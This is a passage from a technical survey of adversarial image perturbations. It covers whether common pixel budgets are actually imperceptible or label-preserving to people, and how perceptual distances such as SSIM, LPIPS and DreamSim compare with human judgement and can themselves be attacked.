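| Zhao and colleagues | 10 groups | One image: perturbed or clean? | not tested | 27.4% of altered images found | 42% of altered images found |

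Much of the gap could come from how willing people were to answer "perturbed". Someone who gives that answer every time finds all the altered images but also flags all the clean ones. Vision scientists therefore combine the hit rate, the share of altered images that people flag, with the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that they flag. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) gives the standard formula,

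d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot distinguish altered from clean images at all.

At 8/255, people in Zhao and colleagues' study flagged 27.4 per cent of altered images and 6.9 per cent of clean ones, which gives a d′ of −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88. They could see some difference but were cautious about reporting it. A viewer with the same d′ who flagged half of the clean images would flag 81 per cent of the altered ones, so detection rates can differ widely between viewers who see the noise equally well.

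Redgrave and Czajka's design gave participants several reasons to flag images, though that calculation does not show how they behaved. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, one clean and the others altered by 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, so four images in five were altered. Seeing several versions of the same bird could also help people learn what the clean one looked like. Before starting, they had seen two labelled examples of a clean image next to an altered one, with a change of 8 levels in one example and 1 level in the other. They still nearly always missed changes of one level.

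False alarms also affect the comparison between budgets. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the hit rate rose from 27.4 to 42 per cent between 8/255 and 16/255, and the false-alarm rate fell from 6.9 to 2 per cent. People's ability to distinguish the images, measured by d′, therefore roughly doubled when the budget doubled, from 0.88 to 1.85.

Every pair in Xu and colleagues' study contained one altered image, so "both the same" was always wrong. They treat 35 per cent correct at 4/255 as no better than guessing among three answers, and conclude that the images were visually indistinguishable. But a person who sees no difference and says so gets every pair wrong. If most of the errors were of this kind, people must have spotted many of the altered images at 4/255. The error rate alone can't show whether they did, because it counts "both the same" answers together with wrong picks. At 16/255,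 88.3 per cent of answers were correct, so the change was plainly visible in most pairs.

Attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible their changes are. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255. They told participants that half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. People picked 84 per cent of the images from one attack, 54 per cent from another, and 30 and 32 per cent from the remaining two. Because all 40 images were perturbed and participants had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the attacks against each other but do not measure how many of the images people would detect.

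The subject of a photograph may also affect how easily people notice a change. Noise is easier to see against the plain sky or blurred background that photographs of birds often have, and on the smooth skin of faces. None of the three studies compared different kinds of photographs under the same conditions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Results also depend on whether people are asked if they can see a perturbation or if the image looks abnormal. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a survey in which ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness judged 100 altered images. At 16/255, they rated almost all of the images as normal but considered the perturbation invisible in only 64.5 per cent. At 32/255, they could see most of the perturbations but rated only 32.7 per cent of the images as abnormal.

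### What a budget of 8/255 guarantees

With a budget of 8/255, the average brightness of any area changes by at most 8 levels, about 3 per cent of the full range. A pixel value more than 16 levels above another stays above it, so the strong edges in a picture remain. An attacker can erase a fainter edge, such as a step of 16 levels, by lowering the brighter side by 8 and raising the darker side by 8, and can create such a step in a plain area in the same way.

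People may notice a change even when it stays within the budget. The median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda at half this size, with the original available for comparison. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that changes of 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful attacks. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not describe its perturbations as imperceptible even at 8/255, because an L-infinity limit alone does not show how much an image is distorted.

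A change can exceed 8/255 and still be imperceptible. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) describe 8/255 as the standard "imperceivable" value for CIFAR-10, but did not adopt it for their own images. They printed small pictures of the ovals that voters fill in on a ballot and asked six election security experts which changes were imperceptible. By majority vote, the panel accepted changes of up to 16/255 over the whole picture, and up to 64/255 when the attack could alter only 20 pixels. Their choices show how much the acceptable budget depends on the image and on where the changes are, although six people judging one kind of printed mark cannot set a limit for photographs.

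To show that a particular attack is invisible, researchers have to test its images on people and measure false alarms as well as hits. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a suitable design. Its perturbations targeted neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. Fifty people judged whether pairs of images were the same or different. For every altered image there were four kinds of pair: altered then clean, clean then altered, both clean and both altered. Always answering "different" would therefore score no better than guessing. At the paper's budget of ε = 1, which is not on the 255-level scale, people were right 51 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing.

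## Seeing the same thing: when the correct label survives the change

Adding falling snow to a photograph of a dog visibly changes the picture, but it still shows a dog. The change preserves the label, meaning that people would give the altered image the same correct label as the original. Label preservation is therefore a weaker condition than invisibility.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines O(x) as the label that people give an image x, with a special value for images they cannot label. A change δ preserves the label if O(x + δ) = O(x). Otherwise, people see either a different object or nothing they can name. Whether the label survives also depends on which labels are available. Turning a tabby into a Persian cat preserves the label if the choice is between cats and dogs, but not in ImageNet,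 which has separate categories for tabbies and Persian cats.

### From a small norm to an unchanged label

Using a norm budget to test a classifier rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The original image has a correct label, and people agree on it.
2. Every image within ε of the original looks the same to people, or nearly the same.
3. Images that look the same, or nearly the same, have the same correct label.

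If all three hold, every image within the budget keeps its label, and a model that changes its answer has made a mistake.

The first premise is fairly safe for clear pictures. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the raters agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered handwritten digits. The second premise is false at common perturbation budgets if "the same" means indistinguishable, because people can often detect changes of 8/255. If it only means "nearly the same", the premise may hold, but then the third is doubtful, because a small visible change can turn a 3 into an 8.

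The conclusion could be true even so. It only requires the budget to be smaller than the smallest change that gives the picture a different label, which Tramèr and colleagues define as

ε*(x) = min{ ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is a different label }.

The distance ε*(x) varies from picture to picture, so a single budget for a whole collection has to be below the smallest ε*(x) in it. Even then, a change within that budget might leave people unable to say what the picture shows.

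Handwritten digits show how small ε*(x) can be. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched MNIST for the closest pairs of different digits and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L-2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25, which leaves it readable, gives an L-2 length of 0.25 × √784 = 7. An L-2 limit that allows this harmless change therefore also allows the 7 to become the 9. The L-infinity norm separates the two cases well, because the two digits are 0.996 apart and the harmless change measures only 0.25. Goodfellow recommended the norm partly for this reason.

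Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L-2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. Any collection with small objects will contain such cases, because covering a small object takes only a small L-2 change.

A better distance would have to place every image that shares the original's label closer to the original than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as recognising the objects. With it and one labelled example of each category, anyone could classify a new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example.

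### Small changes that people see as a different object

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on people. They showed each participant 25 small images and asked which of ten categories best described each one. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw adversarial images meant to fool only a neural network, and a third saw images about as close to the originals but meant to mislead people too. Nobody saw both an original and its altered version.

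For the L-0 test, a researcher made the third group's images by hand-editing 75 MNIST digits, changing as few pixels as possible. For the other two tests, the researchers attacked 100 CIFAR-10 photographs twice at the same distance. One version favoured images with a high SSIM, a computed measure of similarity, and the other favoured images with a low SSIM. The table gives the average percentage of images that people labelled correctly.

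| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-0: about 4 to 5% of pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, L-2: 6 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity: 0.1 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

People misread nearly all the hand-edited digits, and were almost as confident as those who saw the unaltered ones (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). A few well-placed pixels can open the loop of an 8 or close the top of a 4. The network attack changed the same number of pixels, but usually in places that didn't stop people from reading the digit correctly.

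The two CIFAR-10 budgets were large. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, about three times the usual 8/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 levels gives an L-2 length of 6. Sharif and colleagues accepted that people might resist smaller changes and did not argue that published attacks usually mislead people. They showed that the norms and budgets they tested allow changes that alter an image's correct label, so closeness under those norms does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

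### Robust models that ignore a change of digit

A model trained on attacked images to resist such attacks learns to give one answer throughout the region around each original. If the budget is too large, that region can contain pictures of something else, which the model learns to mislabel. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls these pictures invariance-based adversarial examples, meaning that the model's answer stays the same even though the correct label has changed.

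Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits to look like other digits. For each original, their program searched the training images of other digits, rotated and shifted them slightly, and picked the closest match. It then changed the original towards that image, within a limit on the size of the change. In the L-0 version, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried copying only some of the clusters, to avoid unnecessary changes. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

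Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the raters gave the digit the same new label. The L-0 attack succeeded on 55 per cent of the digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average when it did. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21 per cent and the hand edits on 26 per cent. At 0.4, the rates rose to 37 and 88 per cent.

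The jump for hand edits makes sense given how much contrast an editor can remove under each budget. At 0.4, the editor can fade part of a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black around it from 0 to 0.4, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. The rest of the digit can stay fully white, so the faded part blends into the background. At 0.3, two fifths of the contrast remains.

The researchers then checked whether classifiers also gave the new label to the digits that people had relabelled. On the L-0 digits, an ordinary network gave the new label 80 per cent of the time, and five networks designed to resist attacks did so 27 to 58 per cent of the time. On the L-infinity digits at 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label for 33 per cent, while the network trained against PGD at that budget gave it for none. Training with larger budgets made networks less likely to give the new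 label.

One model was mathematically proven to keep the original label on at least 87 per cent of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 digits at that limit, the model kept the original label for 96, but its labels matched people's on only 63 per cent. On the 50 hand-edited digits, they matched on 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected from random guessing. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

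Tramèr and colleagues use a small example to explain why such a model does well on ordinary test digits. Suppose the correct label is the sign of a feature x₁, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1 and has little to do with the label in general, but it matches the label 95 per cent of the time in the data people happened to collect. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.9 can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. Training against that attacker favours a model that uses only x₂. This model matches the original labels on 95 per cent of the attacked test data, but its output stays the same when the attacker reverses the sign of x₁, even though the correct label changes.

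Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image helps to identify 8s and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, even though it is not what makes a digit an 8. Training with slightly rotated and shifted digits made the robust models agree with people more often, though still less often than the ordinary network did.

### CIFAR-10 photographs that people mislabel at 8/255

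In 2020, MNIST was the only image dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations, and Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem to appear on other datasets once training improved. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found signs of it on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255.

They trained networks of many sizes on attacked images and fitted formulas to predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data. Their best network set a record at the time by correctly labelling 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data.

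Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, marking each answer as high or low confidence. GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3 per cent of the whole test set, were invalid.

For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the researchers could see a clear picture of the wrong object. The other images showed nothing that people could identify with confidence. An L-infinity change of 8 levels can produce such images partly because the attack used a robust network, whose gradients tend to add visible features of other categories. A 32 by 32 thumbnail also has little detail, so a faint outline may be all that separates a deer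 from a horse.

On average, the three people labelled about 64 per cent of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 per cent, very close to the predicted limit. A classifier that answered as these people did would therefore lose nearly ten percentage points for disagreeing with labels that often no longer fitted the pictures. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent and the people's estimated score to 96.46 per cent.

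The estimate of 90 per cent is rough because it relies on only three researchers, who knew the purpose of the study. They probably would have made some mistakes on the other 7,371 images, which would lower the figure. Some of their errors also came from the thumbnails themselves, although their accuracy was about a quarter lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. The invalid images are also specific to one network, since attacking another would produce different images. Still, 100 per cent is the wrong target for robust accuracy at 8/255 if the test keeps the original labels.

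### Perturbations that sway people

If the correct label is whatever people say, a perturbation that changes their answer also changes the correct label, so it cannot have fooled them. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by treating the answer people give with unlimited time as correct and a different answer after a glance as an error.

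The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each perturbation pushed a picture towards the other category in a pair, such as cat and dog. The change was 32 levels, large enough to see, but the researchers judged that it didn't change the object's category. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that stopped them examining it further, and then chose between the two categories.

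Noise of this size could cause mistakes just by degrading the image, so the researchers also tested the same perturbations flipped upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the adversarial images than on images with the flipped perturbation. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attacker's category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories.

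Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data. The adversarial version raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval) compared with the flipped version. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors on the adversarial images (13.5 per cent against 8.9 per cent). The researchers acknowledge that the perturbations may have covered informative parts of the pictures, which could explain some of the effect.

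Their main experiments used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. For example, a photograph of neither a cat nor a truck might be altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. If the perturbations had no effect, people would pick the same version as the networks 50 per cent of the time. They did so 3 to 5 percentage points more often in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the change.

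This shift in judgement is consistent but small. One version could look very slightly more catlike without anyone mistaking the object for a cat. A perturbation budget can therefore preserve the correct label while still allowing changes that affect how people see the picture.

Other tests found less agreement between people and networks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that agreement on adversarial images varied widely, and that people seemed to guess from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the answers on offer and other details. Such details are less likely to explain the results of the side-by-side experiments, because both versions came from the same photograph and one experiment used a mirrored copy of the perturbation as the control. The effects in those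 experiments were small, so people may still seldom give an adversarial image the same label as a network does.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe 2023 work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who fooled people on detailed ImageNet photographs with small L-2 changes often described as mostly unnoticeable. People were easier to mislead when the attack used a robust network, and extra viewing time did not always help them find the correct category. On CIFAR-10, about 7 per cent of the test images lost their labels and became invalid when the attack used a robust network at 8/255.

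### Large changes that leave the model's label fixed

An attacker can also destroy what people see while keeping the model's answer the same. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reversed the usual budget. The attack seeks an altered image x′ with

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y,

where y is the original label and f is the model's answer. Each step makes the model more confident in the original label. If the image is still too close to the original, a projection moves it outwards to the required distance, whereas the projection in PGD moves an image inwards.

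Borji attacked CIFAR-10 photographs in this way and asked five people to name the object or say they could not tell. For comparison, they also saw photographs with random noise of the same L-2 length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| L-2 length of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, attacked images | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 9 | 8 |
| People, random noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 8 | 5 |
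| Attacked model, attacked images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At the two largest distances, people answered "cannot tell" about 80 per cent of the time, while the model remained almost completely confident. The model's scores were perfect partly because Borji kept only images on which the attack had worked, but the attack worked nearly every time. A network trained to resist small perturbations, with a robust accuracy of 45 per cent, was just as vulnerable.

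The pilot collected only 12 to 23 judgements of attacked images at each distance above zero, enough to establish the large drop in recognition but not small differences between the attack and random noise. Noise reduced people's recognition about as much as the attack did, so the attack probably had no special way of confusing them. It differed from noise in that the model's answer stayed the same as the image degraded.

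The L-2 distance alone would not reveal this loss of meaning. Sharif and colleagues reproduce CIFAR-10 photographs that had been slightly rotated and shifted. These were about as far from their originals, at 15.8 or more, but were still recognisable.

The model's unchanged answer also doesn't mean that the correct label has survived. The image is now a patch of coloured noise, so it no longer has a correct label, or at least not one that people can read from it. A test that uses the original labels would still count "frog" as correct.

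### Robust classifiers and people on optimised images

An unconstrained attack may produce thousands of images, and asking people about each one is slow. A robust classifier would help if it could judge whether the original label still applies. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how well such classifiers match people's judgments on images very different from ordinary photographs.

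They chose four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 and set them against each other in pairs. For a pair of models f and g and two categories A and B, they searched for an image x that maximised

log f(A | x) + log g(B | x).

To score highly, an image had to make the first model confident in one category, such as "lion", and the second confident in another, such as "race car". An image generator produced every candidate, and an evolutionary search adjusted the generator's noise vector and the balance between the two categories. The process used no source photograph and set no limit on pixel changes. The pictures contained object-like forms, some easy to recognise and others ambiguous.

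Sixty people judged 1,008 of these images, and ten people chose between the two categories for each one. Each person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time. On the images made to target them, the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. They did no better on images that all ten people had put in the same category.

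The design forces part of this result. The two targeted models always disagree, so whenever one matches a person's choice the other does not, and the average across the four models has to be 50 per cent. But the design does not force all four to be close to 50. In simulations where people's choices followed one of the models, that model scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent. None of the real models stood out in this way.

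The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The classifiers were clearly better than chance, but even the best agreed with people only 73.2 per cent of the time. Classifiers that were more robust did not agree with people significantly more often.

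People had to choose one of the two categories, so their agreement does not prove they would have named the same object unprompted. The gap between people and classifiers is still informative because both faced the same choice. Reznik and colleagues point out that training against small perturbations controls a model's answers only near natural photographs. An image optimised without a limit can leave that region, and a robust classifier may then still call it a bicycle after people have started to see something else.

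## Perceptual distances as a substitute for pixel norms

People cannot inspect every image that an attack produces, and pixel norms often fail to reflect which changes people can see. A perceptual distance is a number computed from two images that is meant to follow human judgement of how different they look. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) gives two conditions for matching that judgement: the distance must be large when people see the images as very different, and small when they see them as similar. The first condition matters more when the distance limits an attack, because the attacker can exploit any image that scores as close to the original but looks different.

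### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, dates from 2004. It compares two images x and y in small windows and averages the results. For each window it uses the mean brightness μ and the variance σ² of each image, and the covariance σₓᵧ, which is high when the two images are light and dark in the same places:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The small constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, prevent division by zero.

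Zhou Wang and colleagues, who introduced SSIM, illustrated why it was needed with distorted copies of one photograph. All the copies had the same mean squared error, which is the squared L-2 distance divided by the number of values. Those with altered brightness or contrast still looked good, while the blurred and heavily compressed ones looked much worse.

A single window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to reproduce the effect. Raising every value by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98, while moving each value up or down by 0.1 at random gives about 0.68, although the two changes have the same size under every L-p norm. SSIM also accounts for masking. The same random noise gives about 0.89 in a window with twice the contrast, but only about 0.10 in a nearly flat window with a standard deviation of 0.01.

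SSIM still compares the two images position by position, so it fails on the black and white stripes shifted sideways by one pixel. The covariance becomes negative and SSIM falls almost to −1, its lowest value. A uniform grey square scores about 0.004, so SSIM, like the L-2 norm, rates it as closer to the original than the shifted stripes. SSIM also did worse than the L-3 norm in Sen and colleagues' test.

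### LPIPS and DreamSim

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, was a 2018 attempt to use what image classifiers learn about pictures. It works as follows:

1. Run both images through a classifier such as AlexNet or VGG and record its activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. Each position in a layer has a list of them, with one entry per feature.
2. Divide each list by its L-2 length, so that only the balance between features matters.
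3. Subtract one image's list from the other's at the same position, and multiply each difference by a weight for that feature.
4. Square the results and add them up.
5. Average over all positions in a layer, then add the averages of all the layers.

Suppose a layer has two features and one position, where the first image has activations of 3 and 4 and the second has 4 and 3. Dividing each pair by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights equal to 1, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Halving the second weight reduces it to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

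The LPIPS weights were fitted so that its distances predict human choices as well as possible. The choices come from a dataset called BAPPS, for which people saw a small reference picture and two distorted versions, and picked the version more similar to the reference. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) report scores on the BAPPS test pictures of 63.2 per cent for L-2 distance, 63.1 for SSIM and 69.8 for LPIPS with AlexNet. People themselves score only 73.9 per cent, according to Kettunen and colleagues, because they often disagree with each other.

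DreamSim (2023) compares whole pictures instead of small patches. For each picture, it joins the embeddings from three large vision models (DINO and two versions of CLIP) into one list. The distance between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. DreamSim's designers then adjusted the models to fit human choices from a new collection called NIGHTS. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the NIGHTS pictures as detailed synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, perspective, foreground colour, object shape and the number of items. DreamSim matches 96.2 per cent of the human choices in NIGHTS. A small DreamSim distance suggests that two pictures show similar scenes, but people may still see many differences between them.

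### Attacks with an LPIPS budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, started from an ideal. Let d*(x, x′) be the true perceptual distance, meaning how different two images look to people, and let ε* be the threshold below which people cannot tell them apart. The threshold may vary from image to image. The perceptual threat model contains every misclassified image x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*. (A threat model is the set of changes that a defender assumes an attacker can make.)

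Nobody can compute d*, so they replaced it with a version of LPIPS and called the result the neural perceptual threat model. With φ(x) for the list of all normalised activations, scaled by layer size, the limit is

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This version has no learned weights and takes a square root at the end. In the two-feature example, it gives √0.08 ≈ 0.28 instead of 0.08, so its budgets are not on the same scale as ordinary LPIPS scores.

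Keeping an attack within this limit is harder than clipping pixel values, and Laidlaw and colleagues found two ways to do it. The first, perceptual PGD, alternates steps and projections like ordinary PGD. If A is the table of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value, and g is the gradient of the loss, the best small step is proportional to

(AᵀA)⁻¹g.

The matrix AᵀA has the same form as the one Berardino and colleagues used to predict visible distortions. Its inverse shortens the step in directions that change the activations a lot and lengthens it in directions that change them little. If the activations are ten times as sensitive to one direction as to another and the gradient is equal in both, the step is 100 times as long in the less sensitive direction. When the image leaves the allowed region, the attack uses Newton's method to find a nearby point inside it.

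The second, the Lagrangian perceptual attack or LPA, maximises

J(x′) − λ·max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε),

where J is the loss. Distance costs nothing within the budget and has a price of λ beyond it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by 10 after each of up to five rounds that end outside the limit. If the final image is still outside, the attack projects it back.

To find out how visible the changes were, the researchers showed people on a crowdsourcing site an original photograph and an attacked version, one after the other for a second each, and asked whether they were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers. People answered "different" for 4.1 per cent of identical pairs. The table gives the percentage of attacked pairs people judged different at three budgets.

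| Attack | Budgets | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| L-2 | 2.4, 4.7 and 9.4 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| Moving pixels slightly | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPA | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14 | 27 | 45 |

The average LPIPS distance for each attack and budget had a correlation of 0.94 with these percentages, and predicted them better than L-2 distance or SSIM did. That supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but averages over many pairs do not show how well it predicts whether people will notice the change in a single image. The last two rows also show that attacks with the same LPIPS budget can differ in visibility. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed changes from LPA three times as often as changes from perceptual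 PGD.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers on images from a faster version of LPA and tested them on kinds of attack that the training had not included. On 100 ImageNet categories, their best classifier correctly classified 32.5 per cent of images whichever of five attacks was used: the first four in the table and one that alters JPEG compression data. The figure was 12.3 per cent for a classifier trained on L-2 attacks and 0.5 per cent for one trained on L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, training with LPIPS gave 27.8 per cent against four attacks, compared with 21.4 per cent from training on those four attacks themselves.

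Training with a perceptual budget covered more kinds of change than training with a pixel norm, but accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 72.6 per cent, against 89.1 for ordinary training. LPA with a budget of 0.5 still reduced the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4 per cent.

### Perceptual colour distance

Some attacks use a simpler perceptual measure that needs no neural network. Equal changes in red, green and blue values do not look equally large, and people generally notice a change in green more easily than the same change in blue. The CIEDE2000 formula corrects for this by converting each colour into a lightness and two colour coordinates, then adjusting the difference for people's sensitivity in that range of colours. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) takes the L-2 norm of the colour differences across all pixels to get one number for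 the whole image.

In 2020, Zhengyu Zhao, Zhuoran Liu and Martha Larson replaced the L-2 distance in the Carlini–Wagner attack with this colour distance. The resulting penalised attack can change RGB values a lot if the colours still look alike. They also built a faster attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and reducing the colour distance.

Unlike L-p norms, the measure depends on the original colours, but it still treats each pixel separately, so it cannot account for masking or for the shape of a change.

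### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, so an attacker can optimise against them as well as against a classifier. In one attack on LPIPS, Kettunen and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, then moved the photograph as far as possible towards a completely different picture without exceeding that distance. Across 30 photographs, the results looked wildly different from the originals and were on average about 16 times as far from them in L-2 distance as the noisy copies were, even though their LPIPS distances were no larger.

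They also did the reverse, maximizing LPIPS while allowing only a small L-2 change. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the distance between the altered photograph and its original was 3.1 times the average distance between two different photographs in the collection, though people could hardly see the change.

LPIPS is much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change's length, and Kettunen and colleagues estimated that it grows 112 million times as fast in the most sensitive direction as in the least sensitive. At equal LPIPS, a change in the least sensitive direction can therefore be about √112,000,000 ≈ 10,600 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction. Human sensitivity also varies with direction, but an attacker gains wherever LPIPS is less sensitive than people are.

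Ghildyal and Liu compared several distances on 12,227 sets of BAPPS pictures for which everyone had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. They altered the version that a distance scored as closer until the other one scored as closer. One attack, PGD, could change each value by at most 3.8 levels, and another changed a single pixel of a 64 by 64 image. The flip rates below cover only the sets on which the distance had originally matched people's choice. DISTS is another learned distance, which compares structure and texture in network features.

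| Distance | Agreed with people before the attack (%) | Flipped by PGD (%) | Flipped by one pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-2 | 79.7 | 24 | 43 |
| SSIM | 80.8 | 54 | 18 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4 | 78 | 82 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8 | 88 | 66 |
| DISTS | 91.3 | 21 | 67 |

Before the PGD attack, LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people more often than L-2 distance did. After the attack, LPIPS still gave the correct answer on only 20 per cent of all the sets, compared with 61 per cent for L-2. The researchers judged by their own inspection that the changes were imperceptible and did not measure how many viewers would have noticed them.

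DreamSim was just as easy to attack. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference picture in NIGHTS and left the two versions unchanged. An L-2 change of 0.5 lowered DreamSim's agreement with people from 96 to 46 per cent. A change of 2, which is about a third larger than brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one level, lowered it to 1 per cent.

### More robust distances

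Kettunen and colleagues' repair, E-LPIPS, applies the same random changes to both images, such as shifts, flips, new colours and smaller sizes, and averages the LPIPS distance over many versions. It also compares more layers and randomly switches off a few network units. An attack has to work on all the versions at once. Under the first attack, images moved only 3 times as far as the noisy copies, instead of 16 times, and agreement with human choices stayed at about 69 per cent. But in Ghildyal and Liu's later tests, an attack designed for ordinary LPIPS still flipped 33 per cent of the choices that E-LPIPS had got right.

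*R-LPIPS* (2023) uses adversarial training instead, fitting LPIPS to human choices on attacked pictures. LipSim goes further and offers a mathematical guarantee. Its network f always returns a list of length 1 and satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂,

so a change of L-2 length r can alter the LipSim distance to any other image by at most r. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained this network to imitate DreamSim, then adjusted it on NIGHTS. One version matched 82.9 per cent of human choices on unaltered images. It was provably right under every change of length up to 0.14 on 66.4 per cent of them, and under every change of up to 0.42 on 23.5 per cent. Even the larger of these limits is less than a third of the length of a one-level brightening.

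Croce and colleagues obtained better results in 2025 by making CLIP robust. They trained its image encoder so that changes of up to 4/255 moved the embedding as little as possible, then compared images by the distance between their embeddings. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each distance matched, before and after an attack of 4/255 on the reference picture.

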